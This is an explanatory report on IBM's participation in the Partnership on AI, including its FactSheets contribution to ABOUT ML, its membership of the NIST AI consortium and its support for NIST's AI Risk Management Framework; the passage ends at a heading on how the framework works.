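# IBM in the Partnership on AI and the NIST AI consortium

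## How the Partnership on AI was founded, and what IBM later joined at NIST

IBM, the US computer company, takes part in three efforts to set good practice for artificial intelligence without new laws. In September 2016 it helped found the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit in which companies, civil society groups and academics write guidance on how to build and use AI. In February 2024 it joined a consortium of outside organisations that work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, on AI measurement. It has also publicly supported NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, guidance published in January 2023.

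When IBM co-founded PAI, its AI business was Watson, a brand that grew out of the computer system that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM later sold Watson to hospitals, banks and other large organisations. Today it sells AI mainly as business software and consulting, and its own language models, the Granite family, are mostly small ones that anyone can download. IBM is not competing to build the most capable models, but a supplier to banks and hospitals has a commercial reason to want agreed ways of documenting and measuring AI, apart from any public-spirited one.

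### Five companies, then six

Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google with its London AI lab DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI (PAI) on 28 September 2016, at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) includes a photograph of four of the people behind it: Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM Research. Suleyman and Horvitz were the first co-chairs, according to *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose science advisory board included Rossi.

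TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reprints IBM's press release on the partnership's founding. The companies said they aimed to "advance public understanding" of AI and to work out best practices for it. Members were to research subjects including ethics, fairness, privacy, reliability and how people work with AI systems, and to publish the results under an open licence. Each founder promised money and research resources but named no amount. Rossi said in the release that the partnership would give "consumer and industrial users of cognitive systems a vital voice", a reference to IBM's customers, since "cognitive" was IBM's word for products like Watson.

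The founders also wrote in 2016 that the new body "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". PAI has still worked on policy. In August 2021 it answered NIST's public request for information on what became the AI Risk Management Framework, and its annual report for 2025 describes work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Answering a consultation is not lobbying in the usual sense of pressing legislators for a vote, but PAI does try to influence what governments write.

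Outsiders also saw a public relations purpose. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that the venture aimed at least partly to ease public worry about AI while its members were competing to sell it. When Apple joined four months later, Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, described PAI as a group focused on spreading the message that AI can serve society. Both accounts fit the founders' first aim, public understanding, better than their second.

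Apple joined on 27 January 2017 as the sixth founding company. AppleInsider reported that PAI counted Apple as a founder because it had been "involved and collaborating" before the launch. The original plan was for a board of ten, with one member from each of the five companies and five from outside. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* lists twelve members, with Rossi in IBM's seat. The outside members came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation, the University of California, Berkeley, the Peterson Institute of International Economics, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and OpenAI. The board was due to hold its first meeting in San Francisco on 3 February 2017.

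### Who decides, and who pays

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Google and DeepMind take turns in one shared seat. PAI explained in November 2018, in *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*, that the founding companies' directors serve limited terms on behalf of their employers, so a company can keep its seat when its director changes. IBM has changed its director once, when Rossi's term ended and Roslyn Docktor, IBM's vice-president for technology and science policy, joined the board.

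The equal split means that the companies cannot outvote the other directors, even if they vote as a bloc. But it groups directors by the legal form of their employer, which does not always match their interests. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, counted on the non-profit side in 2017, and its director was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Equal votes also do not guarantee equal influence. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from PAI in October 2020, stating that civil society's role there was shrinking and that PAI had not changed how its member companies behaved.

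Directors' powers are also limited. They oversee the finances, approve the overall research and strategic framework, and vote on every organisation that applies to become a Partner, PAI's word for a member. They do not settle the substance or outcome of individual projects, because PAI says directors should not be able to dictate a recommendation, including one that runs against the founding companies' profits. If the rule holds in practice, IBM's years on the board are evidence that it had a say in PAI's direction, but very little evidence of who wrote any particular piece of guidance. To learn that, one has to look at the working groups and steering committees, where Partners' staff help with the projects.

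IBM and the other five founding companies initially supported PAI with multi-year grants. Every for-profit Partner makes an annual charitable contribution after the board admits it. PAI treats its primary corporate funding as general operating support that is not earmarked, so a company cannot use it to buy a particular study or steer a particular programme. This applies only to primary corporate funding, so PAI could accept other corporate money on different terms.

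In its annual report for 2025, Partnership on AI (PAI) said that 53% of its revenue came from corporations and 47% from philanthropy. It spent 79% of its budget on programmes, research and policy, 13% on governance and administration, and 8% on fundraising. The report does not list IBM's contribution separately. A ban on earmarks addresses the risk that donors will pay for a particular result, but not the risk that PAI will be influenced by the possibility of losing donations. If corporate gifts fell by half, PAI would lose about a quarter of its income. Readers cannot tell from the accounts whether that possibility has ever led PAI to soften a recommendation.

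The chair of the Partnership on AI (PAI) no longer comes from one of its founding companies. In 2026, PAI's tenth year, Jatin Aythora of the BBC succeeded Apple's Jerremy Holland as chair. PAI named Premkumar Natarajan of the bank Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, as vice-chairs.

### NIST and its AI work

NIST is the US government's measurement laboratory. It keeps official time, calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that other laboratories use to check their measurements, and helps industry write technical standards. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice. Its documents become binding only when someone else requires them, such as a legislature in a law or a customer in a contract.

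The US AI Safety Institute was a body inside NIST for testing advanced AI. It followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and its job was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines (NIST, 2024). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page presents as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI still tests models. Its present mandate, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, mainly those related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

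That long name is very recent. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House announced the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to federal agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The centre's new name very probably follows from the order. NIST still used "CAISI" for a model assessment in the summer of 2026, and by 12 October the new name had appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters was relaying a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The risk framework has kept its old title so far, even in the menu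 of NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which NIST last edited the day after the order.

To join the NIST consortium, a company signs a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a standard type of US government contract that dates from the 1980s. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party agree to do research together. Both may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the outside party may contribute money. NIST asks applicants to offer expertise, products, data or models, and it vets each applicant before inviting it to sign. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, a member must name in its CRADA every employee who takes part, even one who helps only informally or for a short time.

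According to the same FAQs, the CRADA as NIST amended it in 2026 restricts what members may say in public. A company may publish one set paragraph, to the effect that it is collaborating with NIST on measurement science and that NIST endorses no product. It may also repost NIST's own announcements, but it must get NIST's clearance before publishing an opinion article. NIST warns that it will act against members who go further. These limits make it harder to find out what IBM or any other member has done in the consortium, so a company's silence is weak evidence that it did nothing.

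The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a document that a company can use without joining anything or telling anyone. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 as guidance on finding, measuring and handling the risks of AI systems, arranged under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST developed it over 18 months through a request for information, several public drafts and a series of workshops. NIST counts more than 240 contributing organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, so contributing does not set a company apart. In July 2024 NIST released a supplement on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In April 2026 it released a concept note for another supplement, on critical infrastructure. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 is being revised.

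### What each body can require of a company

All three arrangements are voluntary, but they ask for different things once a company is in.

PAI can ask a for-profit Partner for a yearly contribution, and its board can reject applicants. Its guidance consists of recommendations that no law obliges Partners to follow. IBM could therefore pay its contribution every year, attend meetings, adopt none of the recommendations, and still be listed as a Partner.

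The NIST consortium is the most binding, because its members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which is a contract. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must meet the agreement's terms, including providing the named staff and following the limits on publicity. These duties concern the joint research and do not require IBM to submit its commercial models for approval or to build them in a certain way. The standard paragraph for members includes the statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". The former AI Safety Institute does evaluate models, under separate voluntary agreements with developers.

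The AI RMF is non-binding, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the AI policy database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A company that praises the framework takes on no duty, and NIST does not check whether the company uses it. Public support for the AI RMF is thus the least demanding of IBM's three commitments, and it means little without evidence of what IBM changed in its own products or practice.

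### IBM's part, 2016 to 2026

- 28 September 2016: IBM and four other companies announce PAI at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York.
- January 2017: Apple joins as the sixth founding company; Francesca Rossi holds IBM's seat on the first full board.
- 26 January 2023: NIST releases version 1.0 of the AI RMF, which IBM publicly supports.
- February 2024: IBM joins the NIST consortium, then called the AI Safety Institute Consortium.
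- June 2025: the Commerce Department turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- 29 May 2026: NIST renames the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, widens its scope and calls for new members.
- 2026: PAI, in its tenth year, lists IBM among its Partners in the annual report for 2025.

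## IBM's board seat and working-group contributions at the Partnership on AI

IBM no longer has a director on PAI's board. On 29 November 2026, Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page listed 17 directors, including one each from Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. IBM is the only founding company without one. It is still a Partner, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*.

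### How IBM lost its director

When Francesca Rossi's term ended, PAI announced Roslyn Docktor of IBM as a new director, along with Christina Colclough of the Why Not Lab and Helen King of Google DeepMind. The announcement very probably dates from 2025, the year Colclough and King joined, according to the annual report.

With Docktor's appointment, the seat passed from IBM's research laboratory to its policy department. Rossi is a researcher who works on preferences and collective decision making, while Docktor runs IBM's public policy agenda on AI, cloud computing, privacy and other subjects, and testifies before legislators, according to Partnership on AI.

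Docktor cannot have held the board seat for long. The Partnership on AI (PAI) annual report for 2025 counts two new board members, Colclough and King, and leaves her out. Either she never took up the seat or she had left it by the time PAI compiled the report. Neither the report nor PAI's 2026 announcement of its new chair and vice-chairs explains her absence. IBM may have given up the seat for good, or it may be between directors.

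There is no sign of a quarrel. PAI gave Rossi one of its two ChangeMaker Awards for 2025, and she said in PAI's *Partnering for Impact* that she was glad to keep supporting its work. Warm words are customary when a founder leaves, though, and they reveal little about IBM's plans.

### The FactSheet

The best record of what IBM's people contributed comes from ABOUT ML, a PAI project on documenting machine learning systems. One of its starting points was an IBM proposal called the FactSheet.

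*FactSheets* proposed that anyone who supplies an AI service should fill in a document about it for customers to examine. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues first posted the paper in 2018 and published it in IBM's research journal in 2019. Thirteen of the fourteen authors worked at IBM, and the other had moved to Microsoft.

They took the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document that companies in telecommunications, transport and other industries use to state that a product meets a standard. The supplier runs the tests itself, whereas certification is stricter because an outside body does the testing. US rules let the makers of many consumer products vouch for their own products this way, but require an approved laboratory to test children's products.

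A FactSheet covers a whole service, which may contain several models. One of the paper's examples is a speech translation service, which might combine a speech recogniser, a translation model and a speech synthesiser, each with its own training data. The customer sees only the combined result. A system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. Customers also tend to be software developers who know less about machine learning than the supplier's data scientists, so the paper calls for something as standard as a food label.

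The proposed questions fall into five groups:

- **Purpose:** what the service does, who should use it, and which algorithms it uses.
- **Basic performance:** which datasets and measures the supplier used for testing, what the results were, and whether anyone outside the company has tested the service.
- **Safety:** known biases, whether people can understand the outputs, how the service copes with data unlike its training data, and what redress exists for people it harms.
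- **Security:** how someone could attack or abuse the service, and which uses it does not suit.
- **Lineage:** which data and settings went into each version, in enough detail for an audit.

Suppliers should report test results separately for relevant groups, such as different ages or genders. They may add results to a FactSheet later but may not delete any, and a change to the service requires a new version.

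The proposal has two weaknesses. First, a supplier may answer "Proprietary" where it does not want to reveal something. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a seller of fraud detection for health insurance claims, who could keep the algorithm secret as long as it named the general type and gave sample outputs with explanations. Second, suppliers have an interest in choosing flattering tests. To address this, Arnold and colleagues wanted standard measures and test conditions, precise enough for customers to repeat the tests. They hoped this would make compulsory outside testing unnecessary. But they also reported that such standards mostly did not exist, so in 2019 suppliers had little to conform to.

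They wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, with certification perhaps coming later for the riskiest uses. They expected customers to ask for them and competitors to follow, much as appliance makers adopted the Energy Star label for energy efficiency. A voluntary system is convenient for a company that sells AI services, but they acknowledged the opposing argument that industry's voluntary efforts should not stand in the way of legislation. Some of their questions would be uncomfortable for IBM too, such as what trade-offs a supplier had made between people's rights and its business interests.

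### How IBM's idea reached PAI

PAI launched ABOUT ML in the spring of 2019, as AIhub's *The Partnership on AI launches initiative to enhance machine learning transparency* (2019) reported. The name stands for "Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles".

IBM was one of at least two sources of the idea. According to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, Hanna Wallach and Meg Mitchell, who had been meeting with other researchers about documentation, suggested that PAI take on the work. Rossi and her IBM colleague Kush Varshney, a FactSheets author, also approached PAI with the idea and contributed to the project both early on and later. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft saw the need to combine the competing proposals in one programme. PAI describes IBM's FactSheet research as "meaningful to this practical effort". This is stronger evidence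 than a claim by IBM would be, although PAI receives money from IBM.

PAI's own editors put the resulting document together, and the evidence does not make IBM its author. Two of the 43 listed contributors are from IBM: Rachel Bellamy, the second author of the FactSheets paper, and Moninder Singh. The list is plainly incomplete, since it omits Rossi and Varshney. It also omits Michael Hind, the third author of the FactSheets paper. PAI does say the document reflects input from the people who wrote the FactSheets paper, so Hind may have contributed that way.

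The list also does not mark who sat on the steering committee. Varshney's curriculum vitae (2026) lists PAI's working group on safety-critical AI for 2018 and 2019 under committees and working groups, but that section has no entry for ABOUT ML. There is good evidence that Varshney helped start the project, but no evidence here that he or Hind sat on its steering committee.

That committee included dozens of people from PAI's Partner organisations. It reviewed the public's comments, guided the revisions and was to approve new releases by "rough consensus", a practice borrowed from the bodies that write internet standards. PAI also had the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab run panels in late 2019 with people whom technology companies seldom consult. One panel had a rideshare driver, a medical student and an office worker, another had people on low incomes and people who work with them,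 and a third had people who help buy technology for public bodies and nonprofits. Changes based on the panels' comments were to be the last before a release. With so many people involved, IBM would have had difficulty pushing through its own design.

### What ABOUT ML kept of the FactSheet

PAI released version 1.0 of the reference document in 2021. Besides FactSheets, it draws mainly on three proposals from other researchers. Datasheets for Datasets is a long questionnaire about where a dataset came from and how people may use it. Data Statements serves a similar purpose for language datasets, with particular attention to whose speech or writing they contain. Model Cards are short summaries of a trained model, including how well it performs for different groups of people.

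| Proposal | What it documents | Typical content | Where ABOUT ML uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSheets | A complete AI service | Purpose, tests, safety, security, lineage | Questions about models |
| Datasheets for Datasets | A dataset | Who made it, why, how, and with whose consent | Questions about datasets |
| Data Statements | A language dataset | Dialect, speakers, annotators | Questions about datasets |
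| Model Cards | A trained model | Intended uses, measures, results by group | Questions about models |

The proposals overlap but can be used together. For instance, a supplier filling out a FactSheet is asked to attach a datasheet for each test dataset that has one.

PAI did not merge them into a single form. It described the *ABOUT ML Reference Document* as a resource for "individual champions", meaning employees who want their company to start documenting its systems. The document mainly advises companies to treat documentation as a routine that runs from the first design meeting to maintenance after release, and to give teams the time, money and executive support to do it. It advises teams to record why they collected their data, how they trained and tested each model, and how they considered the people it affects. It also recommends short, plain documents for the public and longer, more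 technical ones for engineers.

The document's main advice includes at least seven questions that PAI credits to IBM's FactSheet. Two are in the advice on specifying a model, in Partnership on AI's *3.4.2 Suggested Documentation Sections for Models*, and cover what the output is for and which algorithms the service uses. Five more, in Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, cover the test datasets, the test method, the results, known biases or other risks, and whether the outputs are explainable.

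A longer list in the Partnership on AI's *Appendix A* has the twelve FactSheet questions that the IBM paper gave as samples in its main text. The paper's own appendix is much more extensive, and PAI's list leaves out many of its most demanding questions, including whether an outside party has tested the service, whether people agreed to the use of their data, and whether anyone harmed can seek redress.

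The larger ideas behind the FactSheet had less influence. PAI mostly dropped the idea of documenting a whole service. The reference document suggests sections for datasets and models but none for a complete service, and PAI reworded one IBM question to say "service (model) output". A draft chapter, Partnership on AI's *Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles* (2021), keeps part of the idea. It advises teams to record how their datasets and models connect and what could go wrong as a result, which is close to IBM's point that safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole.

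IBM designed the FactSheet for customers, but PAI planned to start with documents for use inside a company, then work out what to publish, and only then spread a common standard across the industry. This order was practical because a company cannot publish records it does not keep, but it delayed the part that would let outsiders check a company's claims. PAI expected the published version to depend partly on what companies were "willing to share".

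These recommendations dropped the declaration of conformity, which is understandable because PAI set no fixed requirements for a company to conform to. According to the *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, there was no consensus on which documentation practices worked best or on what companies should disclose, so PAI offered common themes "rather than a rigid list of requirements".

Both IBM and PAI left room for trade secrets. PAI was more worried about documentation becoming a ritual. It warned that companies might bury important facts among minor ones, or produce something like terms of service that protect a company and inform nobody. It also acknowledged in *Section 2* that transparency alone does not ensure good outcomes. Someone still has to read the document and be able to act on it.

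Progress towards an industry standard has been slow. PAI planned to test its advice in pilots, establish whatever worked as best practice, and then spread it. In June 2024, five years after the launch, it reported on its third pilot in *PAI ABOUT ML in practice Intuit* (2024). Intuit, which makes financial software, wanted to improve how it reviews new AI projects. PAI found that Intuit's technical teams chose their own documentation tools and handled requests for information ad hoc. If this was still true of a company that had volunteered for a pilot, a common industry standard was a long way off.

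### IBM in PAI's other programmes

There is little record of IBM's participation outside ABOUT ML. Varshney served for two years in the working group on safety-critical AI, so IBM took part in it, but his curriculum vitae does not describe his work there.

PAI's newer Enterprise AI Steering Committee would suit IBM, since it deals with the use of AI inside companies and other organisations, IBM's main market. The 2025 annual report describes the committee but does not list its members, and the only person it quotes on the committee's work is Paula Goldman of Salesforce, a business software company. The report also covers PAI's work on AI agents, labour and foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks). The only IBM employee it names is Rossi, who appears for her award. IBM's staff may well have taken part in these programmes, but IBM being a Partner is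 not evidence that they did.

### Did PAI change IBM?

Access Now's main complaint was that PAI had not changed its member companies. Documentation is the fairest area to test that complaint against IBM's record, because it is where IBM and PAI demonstrably worked together.

The order of events supports Access Now's view. IBM's researchers posted the FactSheet proposal in 2018, and by 2 December Varshney and colleagues were demonstrating a way to generate FactSheets automatically at a machine learning conference in Montreal. PAI launched ABOUT ML five months later. IBM was already doing what PAI later recommended, so PAI cannot be credited with IBM's FactSheets. By PAI's own account, IBM supplied ideas that PAI used.

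IBM's researchers kept working on documentation and published a method for creating FactSheets in December 2021. IBM Research gave the FactSheets work internal awards in 2022 and 2023, and gave another award in 2025 for contributions to watsonx.governance, IBM's product for managing AI systems. This suggests that IBM took documentation seriously and saw a business in it, but the work looks like a continuation of IBM's own programme and would probably have happened without PAI. Rebutting Access Now would require an example of an IBM product or policy that changed because of a PAI recommendation, and PAI's account of ABOUT ML's origins does not mention one.

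This does not prove the charge, even for IBM. ABOUT ML began with records for internal use, so outsiders might not see a change even if there was one. Access Now also left before PAI released version 1.0, so it could not have judged that version's effects.

Its other complaint, that civil society's role was shrinking, fits ABOUT ML less well. The contributors included people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and several similar groups, and panels of outsiders had the final say on the text before its release. However, Partners are free to ignore the document these people influenced.

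## IBM in the NIST consortium, from 2024 to 2026

IBM and the Partnership on AI (PAI) both joined the NIST consortium at its launch in February 2024, and both were still members in October 2026. In between, NIST changed the consortium's name, its aims and the contract its members sign. Any particular member's activities there are much harder to establish.

### The call for members and the launch

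NIST called for consortium members on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The formal notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), describes the aim as a new "measurement science" for safe and trustworthy AI, especially for the most capable models. NIST already had its risk framework, but it believed companies could not apply it properly without better ways to test AI systems.

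The notice set out nine tasks. They included writing guidelines that could become industry standards, building benchmarks for capabilities that might cause harm, and working out how to red-team a system, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. Other tasks dealt with ways to authenticate digital content and with the skills people need to work with AI. NIST asked for letters of interest by 2 December.

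Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members. NIST placed it under the US AI Safety Institute and called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet established. NIST's first member list includes IBM, PAI and PAI's five other founding companies. Being listed did little to distinguish IBM, since the list also includes OpenAI, Anthropic, several banks, dozens of universities and the New York Public Library.

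IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave a statement for the launch that appears in PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government’s Consortium on Safety*. He said that "IBM is proud to support the institute through our AI technology and expertise" and praised the administration for making responsible AI a national priority. This publicly committed IBM to supporting the institute, but Krishna did not name a model, a dataset, a researcher or a sum of money, so nobody could check later whether IBM had kept the promise.

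### What joining involves

The contract behind the press statements is more specific. An organisation joins in four steps:

1. **Letter of interest.** The applicant tells NIST what role it wants, what expertise it has, and which products, data or other technical capabilities it would use.
2. **Vetting.** NIST screens the applicant and decides whether to invite it to sign.
3. **Agreement.** The two sides sign the CRADA. It names a principal investigator, who is the main contact for research, and everyone else on the member's team.
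4. **Contribution.** NIST expects expertise in at least one listed field, along with models, data or products, support for joint projects, and space for meetings. It does not guarantee that it will use what a member offers.

NIST says a new team member cannot take part until the agency has returned a signed amendment naming that person. IBM's CRADA should therefore name the company's representatives, but NIST's public lists name only organisations.

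IBM's letter of interest would also be useful, since it should describe what the company originally offered. NIST told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters and warned that it would not treat anything in them as proprietary, so protecting trade secrets would be a poor reason to keep IBM's letter private.

### The first two years

At the launch, NIST gave the consortium five subjects to work on: red-teaming, tests of what models can do, risk management, safety and security, and watermarks for AI-generated content. The consortium also had a task group on chemical and biological security.

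The results of this work are unclear. NIST had promised in 2023 that it would be "open and transparent", but in May 2026 FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In its own announcement that month, NIST credited the consortium with bringing together more than 280 organisations and "laying a foundation" for AI measurement worldwide, but did not name any finished guideline, benchmark or tool. NIST published guidance on generative AI in July 2024 that overlaps with the consortium's subjects, but this does not show that members wrote it.

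It is also unclear which groups IBM joined. Kush Varshney, the IBM researcher who helped start PAI's documentation project, would have been an obvious person to send, but his May 2026 curriculum vitae does not include the consortium in its list of committees and working groups. He spoke on panels at NIST workshops only between 2020 and 2022, before the consortium existed. Since 2023 he has also been a director of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that was on the first member list in its own right. This is a second link between IBM's staff and the consortium, but it is not evidence that Varshney worked in it for either organisation.

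IBM's public comments to NIST do not show what it did in the consortium. NIST regularly publishes drafts and asks for responses, which any company or private person may send without joining anything. IBM has commented on the risk framework in this way. Its comments are good evidence of what it wanted NIST to write, but they are not consortium work. Comments on drafts can also enter the public record, whereas NIST promises the complete list of consortium activities, with their goals and outcomes, to members.

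Work seems to have slowed or stopped before 2026. FedScoop called the May announcement the first news of the consortium in some time. NIST (2026) described the research as "ongoing" in the accompanying formal notice, but two months later it told members that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The later statement is more believable because members would have noticed if it were wrong. NIST did not explain the lull.

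### The new name and the six task groups

NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. It had created a web page for new letters of interest in December 2025, and the consortium's page at NIST already had the new name by March 2026.

The consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption. According to NIST, the consortium's aims include investing in AI-enabled science and promoting the use of American AI. NIST attributed this new direction to President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI and his administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommended using the consortium to develop measurement science.

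Six task groups do the work:

- **Testing and evaluation:** drafts standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.
- **Risk annotation:** helps build a toolkit for ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI.
- **Evaluation methods:** looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI, and decides which matter most.
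- **Limits of generative AI:** works with IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models.
- **Chemical and biological security:** shares ways of measuring AI capabilities that bear on chemical and biological threats. This is the group that NIST is restarting from the earlier consortium.
- **Documentation cards:** writes standard templates for describing datasets, models, whole AI systems and the tests that developers run on them.

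More groups may follow. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), which summarizes the formal notice, lists healthcare, energy, agriculture and law enforcement among further areas of interest. NIST may also set up separate groups for national security research, with extra security rules, and it alone would decide which members could join them.

### Documentation cards

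The documentation group most closely matches the expertise of IBM's researchers, who proposed the FactSheet, which PAI borrowed from for ABOUT ML. NIST wants the new templates to draw on existing best practice and community comments, so IBM has relevant experience to offer. Whether IBM belongs to the group is not public.

In July 2026, NIST published a draft on the same subject, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It proposes one template for datasets and another for models, and advises companies on how to organise the work of filling them in. Amironesei and Dunietz wrote it for NIST's "zero drafts" project, which began in March 2025. In that project, NIST prepares an early version of a standard and then hands it to the private committees that write standards. The foreword does not mention the consortium, so the draft is not evidence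 of anything the task group's members did, though the group may well help with later versions.

NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and plans to publish a final version and send it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If that committee and its international counterpart both accept the proposal, members from many countries will negotiate the text, and NIST will be "just one voice among many". Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

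NIST's draft is closer to IBM's original idea than ABOUT ML was in two respects. It contains requirements as well as advice, so a company that claims to follow it must meet them, and others can check the claim. This resembles the FactSheet's declaration of conformity, which ABOUT ML dropped. The draft also covers documents for the public from the start, whereas PAI had left these for a later stage.

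But the draft leaves out the FactSheet's main point, that suppliers should document a complete service. Amironesei and Dunietz leave complete systems for future work because, they say, there is too little literature on documenting them to base a standard on. They define a model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters (the numbers it learns in training). The template therefore does not cover a separate filter that blocks a chatbot's harmful answers, even though customers always use the chatbot with the filter in place.

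That is a fair reason for caution in a standard, but it also gives IBM an opportunity. The task group's remit covers whole systems, so a member with IBM's experience of FactSheets could help fill the gap. IBM would also have a commercial motive, since it sells software for managing AI systems. According to Amironesei and Dunietz, industry in particular has told NIST that standard documents would save time and effort.

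### The dispute over "safety"

The Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and NIST removed it from the consortium's name a year later. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted the parallel, and FedScoop described both changes as part of a turn away from safety under President Trump.

NIST says it has broadened the consortium. It says the new name reflects "augmented goals" and that much of the earlier work will continue. On this account, the consortium still covers safety, alongside innovation and adoption.

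The fields of expertise that NIST asks members to bring are a better test than the name. In 2023 there were 17, and in October 2026 there were 11. NIST removed seven:

- AI safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- fairness
- red-teaming
- how people and AI systems work together
- "socio-technical" methods, which study a system together with the people and institutions around it

NIST added one field, security vulnerabilities, and kept the more technical or neutral ones, such as measurement, documentation, explainability and economic analysis. It also replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" throughout the list, in line with the president's order on terminology, but this did not change the list's substance.

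The critics are right that the consortium's stated purpose has changed. If it had only added goals, it would have had no need to stop asking for experts in fairness or red-teaming.

The damage to the consortium's work may be smaller and is probably uneven. NIST chose to restart the group on chemical and biological security, which deals with some of the most serious risks of advanced AI. Several organisations that study dangerous capabilities or loss of control, including METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, were on the first member list and are still members. Work on fairness has fared worse. The group on the limits of generative AI has "bias" in its official title, but NIST describes its goal as reliable language models for intelligence analysis, which is quite different from testing whether an AI system treats job applicants or borrowers equally. A firmer judgment would need a record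 of what the old consortium achieved, which NIST has not published.

The change is awkward for IBM because Krishna had promised support for an AI Safety Institute and for responsible AI, and NIST has since dropped both terms. But it does the company little harm. IBM sells AI to other businesses, so it has good reason to stay in a consortium that now works on measurement and adoption.

### IBM's membership in 2026

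IBM stayed in the consortium. Both IBM and PAI are on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. The list has about 190 entries, including a few near-duplicates, while NIST had earlier counted more than 280 organisations. Founding members no longer on the list include Databricks, Hugging Face, Bank of America and the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

The new contract may explain much of the drop. Existing members did not have to apply again, but NIST's announcement said they "must" sign an amendment accepting the changes. The formal notice said only that NIST "may" ask them to. By late July NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members whose agreements were still active. IBM probably signed, because it is on the October list, but this assumes that NIST removed members that did not sign. The list has no signing dates, and NIST has not explained how it decides whom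 to include.

The amendment also requires IBM to use the one approved paragraph when it describes its membership in its own statements. NIST pointed to that paragraph when asked whether members could call themselves "Member NIST AI Consortium" on LinkedIn or write that they were excited to join. Krishna's 2024 statement would break the rule today unless NIST approved it first.

Such a rule is sensible, since companies like to use a government agency's name in their advertising. But it also prevents outsiders from telling members apart, because a company whose engineers wrote half of a template would publish the same words as one that never sent anyone to a meeting. If IBM uses the paragraph, readers learn only that it is a member, which NIST's list already shows.

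The amendment also cannot explain the lack of information from 2024 and 2025, because NIST introduced it only in 2026. The original agreement may have had a similar clause, but NIST was still free to publish the consortium's results itself.

Better evidence would have to come from NIST. For example, the agency may acknowledge significant contributions in the final version of its documentation guidance. An acknowledgment of IBM would show that the company helped with the text, but NIST would still need to specify whether that help came through the consortium or the public comments.

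## IBM's support for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

IBM's involvement with the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is easier to trace than its part in the consortium, because NIST publishes the comments it receives on drafts. IBM sent comments in 2021, 2022 and 2024. It has also recommended the framework to the Trump administration and sells software for the kind of testing and record-keeping the framework describes. It is much harder to tell whether the framework has changed anything IBM does.

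### How the framework works

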